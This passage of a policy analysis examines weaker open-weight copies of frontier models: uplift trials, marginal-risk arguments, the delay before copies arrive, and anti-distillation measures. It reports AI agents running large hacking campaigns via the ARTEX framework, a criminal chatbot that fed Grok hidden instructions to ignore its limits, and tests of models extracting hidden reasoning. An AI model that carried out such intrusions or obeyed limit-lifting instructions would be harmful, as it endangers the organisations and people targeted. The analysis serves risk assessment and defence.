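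The trial is also weak evidence about better models. Many of the errors that held people back were in sequences and lists of materials, and newer models may make fewer such errors. Users also improve with practice, and the participants had only four hours of training in using AI. The result doesn't cover people with several years of laboratory experience, who might need help with only one or two steps.

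Trials of this kind are slow, which makes the problem worse. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results six months later, in February 2026. If open models are only about four months behind, somebody may release one as capable as the tested models before the results appear. A developer who waited for a trial before deciding how much to protect a model would often be too late to keep that level of ability from the public.

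### Is there a minimum level of competence?

One argument against worrying about weak copies is that serious harm requires a minimum level of competence. A weapon that doesn't work hurts nobody, and a half-finished exploit doesn't open a system. If so, a copy below that minimum would be harmless, however many people used it. Active Site's main result fits this view, because people with AI got through more of the steps but didn't finish more often.

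The opposing argument is that help comes in degrees. A model that does only half the work still helps a skilled user, who can do the rest. The partial progress in the same trial fits this view equally well, since someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve.

Even if a task has a sharp minimum skill level for each person, the number of people who succeed can rise gradually as a model gives more help. Suppose 1,000 people want to commit some crime and their skill is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Anyone whose skill plus the model's help reaches the required level succeeds. The original model adds 20 points and the copy adds 10.

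| Level the task requires | Succeed with no model | Succeed with the copy | Succeed with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 50 | 150 | 250 |
| 115 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

For the easier task, the copy gives half as much help and produces half as many new criminals. Even the most skilled person can't complete the harder task with the copy. The minimum-competence argument works only in cases like this, where nobody who might try the task can complete it. It also fails quickly as copies improve, since a copy that added 16 points would let the ten most skilled people complete the harder task.

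Fraud is closer to the easier task, because some people already commit it without AI. Taking over a well-defended browser looked more like the harder task for most users until 2026. Biological weapons may fall between the two, since a few specialists have the skill but hardly any of them want to use it.

Experts need less help from a model than novices do, but they may get more out of a flawed one because they can correct its mistakes. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior biology experience or general reasoning ability changed how much AI helped and found no clear effect. But nearly all their participants were beginners, and only the cell-growing task had enough successes for the comparison, so the trial can't settle whether weak copies help experts more.

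### Judging each release against the last

Developers who release open models often argue that a new model adds little to risks that already exist. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) gave this argument its standard form. It defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk from deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search.

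*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their six-step method. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and looks at existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of how much risk open models add, considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the evidence for marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse, and that earlier studies had disagreed partly because each covered only some of these steps. The criticism was fair, because showing that a model can explain something dangerous is little evidence of marginal risk if the same explanation is on the first page of a web search.

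Kapoor and colleagues gave the automated search for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk, because people had dealt with similar tools before. That example has aged badly. By late 2026, an open model could solve about four-fifths of a set of real exploit tasks, according to its developer. This doesn't refute their method, and they expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. But a conclusion from 2024 is no longer evidence of safety, and someone has to redo the analysis whenever a much better model comes out.

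The main reply to the marginal-risk argument is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a certain attack succeeds 1% of the time with a search engine. Ten open models come out in turn, and each makes success 1.25 times as likely as the one before:

1% × 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3%

Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds little to what is already available. The first model raises the attack's chance of success by a quarter of a percentage point, and the last raises it by just under two. Together the models make the attack about nine times as likely to succeed, though nobody decided to accept an increase that large.

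The companies' thresholds avoid this problem where they use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, always uses the tools available in 2021, so nine earlier models don't make the tenth count as less dangerous. However, all three companies can consider other developers' models later, when they decide which safeguards are enough.

Google reasons that its release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic has promised to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds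 little to the total risk. If an argument about marginal risk is a major reason for going ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

A weaker copy can therefore be dangerous indirectly, by giving the original's developer a reason to relax its protections. OpenAI's rule limits this risk by requiring its safeguards to stay stronger than the other developer's, but the company could still lower them partway toward a careless competitor's level. A weaker copy is a poor reason to do so, because the original would still add abilities that the public doesn't have.

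The reply about small increases also has limits. Ten models of equal ability don't make an attack ten times as easy, and defences may improve between releases. Marginal risk is still the right measure for a developer deciding whether to withhold a model, because withholding it prevents very little if an equally capable one is already free to download. But a series of such decisions isn't evidence that the total risk is small.

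### Many weak users or a few strong ones

Uplift describes what happens when one person tries. The total harm also depends on how many people try. If each of them makes one attempt:

harmful acts = number of misusers × chance that each one succeeds

Suppose 1,000 people misuse an original model, because its developer bans most of the others who try, and each has a 10% chance of success. They would commit about 100 harmful acts. If 20,000 people misuse a weaker copy that anyone can download, each with a 2% chance of success, they would commit about 400. Each person is one-fifth as likely to succeed with the copy, so the copy does more total harm once more than five times as many people misuse it.

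These totals include people who would have succeeded anyway. If every misuser would have had a 1% chance of success with a search engine, the original adds 90 acts (1,000 × 9%) and the copy adds 200 (20,000 × 1%). If that chance were 1.8%, the original would add 82 and the copy only 40. The two add the same number when the chance with a search engine is about 1.6%. So a large number of users makes a copy dangerous only if the copy is clearly better than what they already had.

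This arithmetic fits fraud and routine hacking fairly well. Many people are willing to commit these crimes, and a cheap, private tool that doesn't refuse requests could plausibly attract more of them. A failed attempt usually has few consequences for them. The harm also grows in proportion to the number of crimes, so 400 thefts of the same size do four times as much damage as 100.

Wider access is unlikely to make up for a copy's weakness when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Few groups have ever tried to build a weapon that could kill thousands of people, and a free download is unlikely to multiply their number by twenty. Suppose ten groups would try, with a 1% chance of success using the original and a 0.01% chance using the copy. The copy would need 1,000 such groups to cause as much expected harm. If the copy falls below the minimum competence the task requires, no number of groups would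 be enough.

That doesn't make the copy's contribution negligible. If ten groups each have a 0.01% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 1,000. If a success would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is about 1,000. But nobody can measure a success rate that low. Even if none of the 77 people in a trial group succeeded, the true rate could easily be 3%, which is 300 times as high. For catastrophes, the answer therefore depends almost entirely on a success rate that people have to estimate using their judgement.

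The number of users still matters for biological weapons, though in a different way. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it said its main weapons scenario involved "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". People with both the skill and the desire to use such a weapon are very rare, so wider access makes it more likely that one of them has an unguarded model. A capable open-weight copy gives nearly all of them access at once. Another copy of the same quality then adds little danger, but a better one could add a lot.

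## What have attackers done with weaker models?

In autumn 2026, hackers used open models that were behind the frontier to break into South Korean financial firms and several countries' foreign ministries. The models carried out familiar kinds of attack, but much faster than people could and against many more targets. AI-assisted attacks overall rose sharply in the same months, but the published counts don't separate attacks that used open models from those that used frontier models through stolen or resold accounts.

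### The rise since September

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described the rise in AI-driven attacks that November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency largely blames hacking software known as agentic offensive frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to company-hosted models.

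A framework is software that guides a model through each step of a job, in this case an attack. Experts build similar software around ordinary models.

The NCSC found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. The frameworks did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do, but they worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also "noisy", which made them easy to detect, and standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. One would expect noisy attacks from unreliable models, because they fail often.

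The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems whose owners hadn't installed security fixes. But three weeks before the November assessment, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two are compatible, since many of the autumn attacks relied on forgotten keys and careless settings, which attackers can use without finding a new flaw.

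The most common framework is ARTEX. Its developers released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, where organisations have their own systems attacked to find weaknesses. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the FBI traced malicious use back to at least August. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A later count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after that date. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but the software clearly kept spreading after it left GitHub.

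On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning extended an earlier alert about ARTEX to all tools of this type (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The bureau named no victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous incidents", but gave no number and did not separate failed attempts from break-ins.

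Kapko (2026), *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with one day of October left. Part of the increase may come from knowing what to look for. CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) on 7 October, and investigators who have studied one ARTEX attack can recognise the next more easily.

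### Japan's breach reports

The rise looks even sharper in Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in October.

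It is unclear how many of these breaches involved AI. Nippon.com says only that many "are thought" to have. Attacks on shared service providers may also have inflated the count, because one break-in can produce many reports if each affected customer files its own. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) cites a private survey that found 52 breaches at such providers in November, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer. An attack on one provider, Plaid, affected about 2,200 companies. The Plaid attack came too late to explain October's jump, but smaller attacks of the same kind could account for some of it.

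### Cases in which investigators identified the model

Investigators have named the model in only some of the attacks. The table lists three cases involving open models and one in which the model is unknown. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes the South Korean and Ukrainian cases, and *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes the other two.

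| Case | Model | Where the model ran | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial firms, 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, helped by GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Not reported | Ran attacks that collected sensitive records in bulk |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek, plus a model CrowdStrike couldn't identify | Not reported | Chose and ran commands against more than 200 organisations |
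| Educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, reported in 2026 | Not named | The attackers' own server | Spread through the network after people had broken in |
| APT28, a Russian group, in Ukraine, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models | Wrote commands for malicious software |

Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. Vehent describes the models used in the attacks as mid-tier and open-weight. This description fits DeepSeek and GLM better than Grok, a US commercial model that the attackers probably used through an account.

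"Mid-tier" is also relative. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had done slightly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's in-house exploit test. The South Korean attacks required much less skill than that, because they relied on services that didn't properly check whether a user was entitled to see a record. Vehent says testers have been reporting this type of mistake for twenty years. A considerably weaker model might have been enough.

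### What the models added

The Vapor Panda campaign shows most clearly what a model does during an attack. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks that began on 17 October and reached organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. People chose the targets and gave instructions at important points. The agents did most of the work in between, and tried another approach when one failed. CrowdStrike told Kapko that a human attacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could enter more than 1,500.

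The attacks' success rate is much less clear. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140 organisations, were confirmed or probable victims. But it confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine, under 5% of the targets. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) adds that CrowdStrike's report cites no confirmation from a government or a victim. Still, nine break-ins in 11 days would be a serious result for one campaign, even if the other 130 or so were false alarms.

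The campaign also shows why cheap models appeal to attackers. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rates UK AISI calculated for its simulated network attack, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Claude Opus. These figures are rough, because Vapor Panda may have used a different DeepSeek model and real prices depend on how much text the model rereads. A government could afford either amount for one important target, but across 200 targets the difference could be more than $200,000.

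The best-documented attacks using such frameworks involve people who were already skilled, though Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns, plausibly, that the frameworks lower the skill an attacker needs. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, and Cornelißen's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that the group probably used the framework to gain more access in less time rather than for a new kind of mission. In the attacks on educational institutions, the attackers broke in by hand and spent about a day exploring. Two weeks later they installed the agent, which helped them take over the main administrator accounts within three to four days.

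The models mostly helped these attackers attack more targets. It is harder to tell whether they helped anyone break into a system that would otherwise have been beyond them. The South Korean attackers are unidentified, so they could have been novices, but nothing published so far shows that they were.

### Frontier models and resold access

Before 2026, most of the well-documented misuse involved models that a company hosted. Vehent lists several cases in which the company closed the accounts. Microsoft and OpenAI closed those of five state-linked groups in February 2024, and OpenAI had disrupted more than forty malicious networks by October 2025. Anthropic shut down a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work without human involvement.

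Anthropic said the September 2025 campaign had about 30 targets and succeeded against only a few. Thirteen months later, Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations, mostly with an open model. It didn't need a leading US model to run a larger campaign, but this doesn't mean that DeepSeek was better at hacking than the older Claude. Vapor Panda also had a ready-made framework and may have been more ambitious.

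Some attackers get access to hosted models through other people's accounts. Microsoft said in 2025 that a group it calls Storm-2139 had used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's AI services and resold the access to people who used it to make abusive images. Criminals who buy access this way can use the strongest public models, but the developer can still detect the misuse and cut it off.

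Vehent argues that open weights remove this control, which is true when attackers run the model themselves. The reports on South Korea and Vapor Panda don't say whether the attackers did. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, and CrowdStrike's phrase "another commercial LLM" suggests that Vapor Panda may have been a paying customer. If so, DeepSeek could have records of the attacks. In the Ukrainian case, Hugging Face could have cut off the malware's access to Qwen.

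However, attackers have run open models without a host. Vehent cites Google researchers who saw a China-linked group install them inside cloud accounts it had broken into. The group avoided the models' developers and used its victims' computing power.

Criminals also sell chatbots that they advertise as unrestricted. The best known is WormGPT, which appeared in 2023 and helped buyers write fraudulent emails and malicious code. Its seller said it was based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that was far weaker than ChatGPT. The security company SlashNext had it write a fraudulent email to an employee and found the email persuasive. A weak model can do well at writing such emails because they need to fool only some of their readers.

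In 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, examined two newer services that used the WormGPT name. One sent requests to xAI's Grok with hidden instructions to ignore its limits. The other used Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. xAI could close the first service's account, but Mistral had no similar way to stop the second. Since the first service ran on Grok, counting every criminal chatbot as a modified open model would exaggerate the role of open models.

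### Why the model often stays unknown

An AI company can see misuse of its own service but not what people do with a model on their own computers. The older record would therefore consist mostly of cases involving hosted models even if criminals had used open models just as often. The open-model cases of 2026 don't prove that attackers have switched to open models, because investigators may only have become better at finding such cases.

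The evidence for the two best cases also depended on mistakes by the attackers. CrowdStrike recovered ARTEX settings and session records from the South Korean attackers' own servers, and Vapor Panda's control server sometimes exposed its agents' transcripts to the internet. Attackers who secure their servers are less likely to be documented, and they may use different models.

Victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used. Vehent notes that the requests in South Korea looked like normal use of the services, and that only the overall pattern revealed an attack. The FBI has published signs that can point to the ARTEX framework, but ARTEX works with whichever model its user chooses, so recognising it doesn't show whether the model was open, resold or paid for in the normal way.

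### Extremists and biological weapons

Extremists have used AI in real attacks too, though the public evidence rarely shows whether they used weak or strong models. Tech Against Terrorism, which also tested models with their refusals removed, keeps a record of plots and attacks in which AI was of practical use. It lists more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Some of the attackers would have gone ahead without AI, so it did not necessarily cause those deaths.

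Attackers don't always look for an unrestricted model. Police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him only information already public, along with warnings. Police can often recover such conversations from a suspect's devices or from the company. A model running on a private computer may leave fewer traces, so known cases probably overrepresent popular chatbots.

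Up to the end of 2025, there was no publicly confirmed biological attack in which the attacker had used an AI model, and the official warnings of autumn 2026 concern hacking. The lack of a confirmed attack is only weak reassurance, because biological attacks are rare. Even if AI caused an extra one every five years on average, there would still be a 55% chance of seeing none in three years. Failed attempts can also go unrecognised. When Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell, but years passed before anyone confirmed what it was.

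## What does the delay between an original and its copies buy?

The open models that hackers used in autumn 2026 were months behind the best closed ones. But a copy that trails the newest model can still be more capable than a model that worried its developer a year earlier.

In hacking, a follower model has already given the public an ability that OpenAI thought needed extra protection. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that its models' scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach its High threshold, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached that threshold, as a precaution. In June 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. UK AISI found it about as good as GPT-5.3-Codex on short hacking tasks, and CAISI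 found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

Something similar may have happened in biology. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025. It scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's general index, and an open-weight Qwen model released two months later scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap and the index doesn't measure weapons knowledge, so this is only weak evidence.

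### How long is the delay?

For its July 2026 estimate, UK AISI gave open and closed models the same 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest require ten years of experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. UK AISI then matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and counted the months between their release dates.

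On these tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the delay at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

V4-Pro doesn't quite fit that range. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model at hacking even at release. V4-Pro must therefore have trailed the leaders by more than seven months. The estimate depends on two open models, and the 2025 figures come from internal tests. UK AISI also warns against using its result to predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

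Other researchers have measured general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each open release with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index from Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models* used 17 separate benchmarks, eight of them private.

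| Estimate | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
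| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The gap between public and private benchmarks probably arises because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and those questions may also end up in its training text by accident. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that Kimi K3 was tuned to public tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but the private benchmark results also suggest this. Misuse resembles a private test more than a public one, because nobody tunes a model to a particular victim's network.

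The measured delay also depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best US open model, was 177 days behind that day. The delays for older releases in Raschka's review also vary, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 to 130 for DeepSeek's R1.

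Estimates can also leave out the most important closed models, those that laboratories haven't released. Raschka counts only models the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The delay is longer when measured from the day a laboratory first has an ability, but outsiders benefit from the extra time only if the laboratory warns them or shares the model.

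Hacking doesn't always lag behind a model's other abilities. It did for Kimi K3, but CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in hacking to the more recent Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI saw it shrink in hacking, but Epoch's later estimate for GLM-5.3 is back at 6 to 7 months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring this trend with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. Once a test becomes easy, every good model scores near the top and the gap seems to vanish. For hacking, about half a year is a reasonable planning figure, but it could easily be off by several months either way.

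### From a data centre to a desktop

Someone who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. That is more than forty times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Most people who want to use the model must therefore rent servers or pay a company that hosts it, and that company may notice misuse.

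Smaller models remove this last check within about a year. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of its analysis on Longterm Wiki. Epoch cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. The finding is more than a year old and covers general tests, not long hacking operations.

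*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score also falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If that held for hacking, an $85 attempt on UK AISI's simulated network would cost about $9 to $17 a year later.

### The argument from preparation time

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why there is usually a delay. Better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so more developers can develop it. But the developers with the most computing power use the same methods and tend to reach new abilities first. They can therefore discover a dangerous capability before it spreads, warn others and help to build defences.

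Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to keep others from gaining an ability will eventually fail because reproducing it keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed falls about sixfold each year, so training that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. Toner would rather use the buffer to make society harder to harm.

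The value of the buffer depends on how fast defenders work:

time exposed = time needed to prepare − delay

If preparing for a new ability takes eight months and copies arrive after five, people are exposed for three months. Another month of delay would cut that to two. If preparing takes only four months, the extra month adds nothing. The delay starts over with each new ability, so defenders who always need eight months will be exposed each time.

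The argument holds only if the first developer recognises the danger, tells the right people and protects the original in the meantime, and if defenders can get a strong enough model. Early open release can help with the last condition. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

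### What defenders have to finish

To protect software from hacking, somebody has to find the flaws, the software's maintainers have to repair them, and users have to install the repairs. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations to try to start this work early. But finding flaws faster can create a backlog for the maintainers, who must sort real flaws from false reports and check that each repair doesn't break something else. Some hospital and factory equipment is hard to update, so its owners need to isolate it from the rest of the network.

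Delays in the last stage, getting repairs to users, can undo the gains from the earlier stages. GLM 5.3's Firefox exploits cost roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI. The model started from published repairs that had not yet reached users, so it didn't matter how far it trailed the frontier at finding flaws. Software makers can shorten this exposure by shipping repairs sooner after publishing them.

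A longer delay also does little for organisations that ignore old problems, as many victims of the autumn attacks had. A few more months without open models wouldn't have protected an organisation that wasn't using the time to fix those problems.

Biological defences take longer. Makers of synthetic DNA can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, health services can watch for unusual outbreaks, and governments can stockpile protective equipment. Order checks could begin quickly because they mostly require rules and software, though a buyer could avoid them by finding one supplier that doesn't check. Vaccines take much longer. Even in 2020, when development was exceptionally fast, eleven months passed between the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence and the first US authorisation of a vaccine.

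A buffer of about half a year therefore covers only work that is already well under way. This is somewhat less of a problem in biology, because an attacker with a capable model still needs months in a laboratory and may fail. Good outbreak detection and protective equipment also work against natural diseases, so governments can pay for them without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous.

### Catching copiers

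Developers can also try to lengthen the delay by obstructing distillation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) gives a timeline for the campaign that OpenAI disclosed that September. OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that seemed designed to extract the model's hidden reasoning. By 28 July there were 15,000 suspicious users, and OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation.

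Four weeks may have been long enough for the copiers to gain something useful. Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a model's mathematics with 1,000 worked solutions, so it could have been enough for one in sixteen of those July prompts to work. OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened sign-up, expanded its monitoring and fixed the fault the campaign had used. It attributed a core group of the accounts to people working for Moonshot, but published no technical evidence for this.

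Banning accounts doesn't delay copiers for long on its own. When Anthropic banned accounts in campaigns it had detected, replacements appeared within hours, according to Just Security. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with unrelated ones. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see, because a campaign spread across several services can look small to each of them.

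Honest customers can look suspicious too. The Frontier Model Forum points out that every common method of distillation also has legitimate uses. For example, a teacher might ask a model to grade answers and explain the marks, and a copier might do the same to collect training data. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 customers are copiers, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 copiers and 999 honest customers.

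### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) argues on safety grounds for keeping a model's full reasoning secret. The company trained two student models from the same base model, one on a teacher model's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The student trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher on hacking tests, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). After a little reinforcement learning, it still scored higher when both students had plenty of computing power to work with, but the other student scored slightly higher when they had less.

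The lead is therefore real but not overwhelming, and a copier can still learn from summaries. In the experiment, reasoning about purely defensive tasks also taught skills that carry over to attacks, much as harmless chemistry answers passed on some hazardous ability.

OpenAI tested its new protections with six AI models that tried to extract hidden reasoning. Their success rate for reasoning from an earlier turn of a conversation fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current turn, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If real copiers did as well as the test models, they would need about 1,850 attempts to collect 1,000 records from earlier turns with GPT-6 Astra, and 500,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra. That many attempts would cost more and be easier to notice. But OpenAI chose the attackers for this test, and real copiers will look for methods it didn't include.

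A measure that makes copies weaker can also make it harder for honest developers to catch the original's mistakes. If a developer edits an earlier message in a conversation, OpenAI's service now discards the reasoning that followed it. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to see when an agent is going wrong. An agent's reasoning isn't always an accurate account of what it is doing, as O’Shei concedes, but it is often the first warning.

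### Giving copiers worse answers

The three US agencies also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that copiers gain less from them. Choraria, Savani and Varshney (2026) describe ways to do this by changing a model's written reasoning so that student models learn less from it, while the original model still performs well.

Copiers can check the data they collect for such countermeasures, and the agencies' own advisory says that Chinese companies run quality checks to do this. A copier can also discard the damaged examples or change how it trains the student model, which can then recover much more of the ability than a simple test of the defence would suggest.

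False alarms do more harm when a company degrades its answers than when it bans accounts. A banned customer knows it and can appeal, but a hospital or security team may act on subtly worse answers without realizing it. Companies could reduce the harm by changing only the reasoning and keeping the final answer correct, but copiers could still train on that answer.

Identity checks are more transparent. Requiring documents or a verified company makes it more expensive to create thousands of accounts. But the checks also exclude people who lack accepted documents or have good reasons for privacy, and resellers can still pass requests through real customers' accounts. A company could limit the burden by requiring identification only for the strongest hacking abilities or very heavy use.

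### How much time would this add?

Nobody has measured how many months these defences add. The US agencies report that distillation gives Chinese companies "significantly shorter" development timelines, but give no figure. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, argues that distillation helps China remain a faster follower. China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' accusations and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

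Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150.0, with about one-eleventh of the training computation by Epoch's estimates. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an elevenfold saving should take roughly 16 months, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5. Distillation could account for some of the ten-month difference, but so could Moonshot's own engineering, published research and errors in the computation estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative. Stopping distillation completely might therefore delay copies by months, but probably not years, and it would not delay copies made by modifying a model that is already public.

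### Which laws reach a copy?

Most laws on frontier models start with the amount of computation used in training. Developers can calculate it before training begins, and it used to be a fair guide to ability. It works poorly for a distilled model because part of the model's ability comes from computation that another company paid for.

| Model | Estimated training computation (operations) | Above the EU's 10²⁵ line? | Above California's 10²⁶ line? |
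|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

By Epoch AI's estimates, the two open models fall below both the EU's and California's compute thresholds, and even GPT-5 falls below California's. If training became six times more efficient each year, an ability that first required 10²⁶ operations would need less than the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

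California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other major changes to an earlier model, so a company that modified a model already above the threshold would seem to have a frontier model too. The law has no similar rule for distillation, so the teacher's training doesn't count towards the student's total. The law's strictest requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

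The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computation for it cost more than $5 million. But the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small company could have distilled one without being subject to those duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the revised version may not include the distillation clause.

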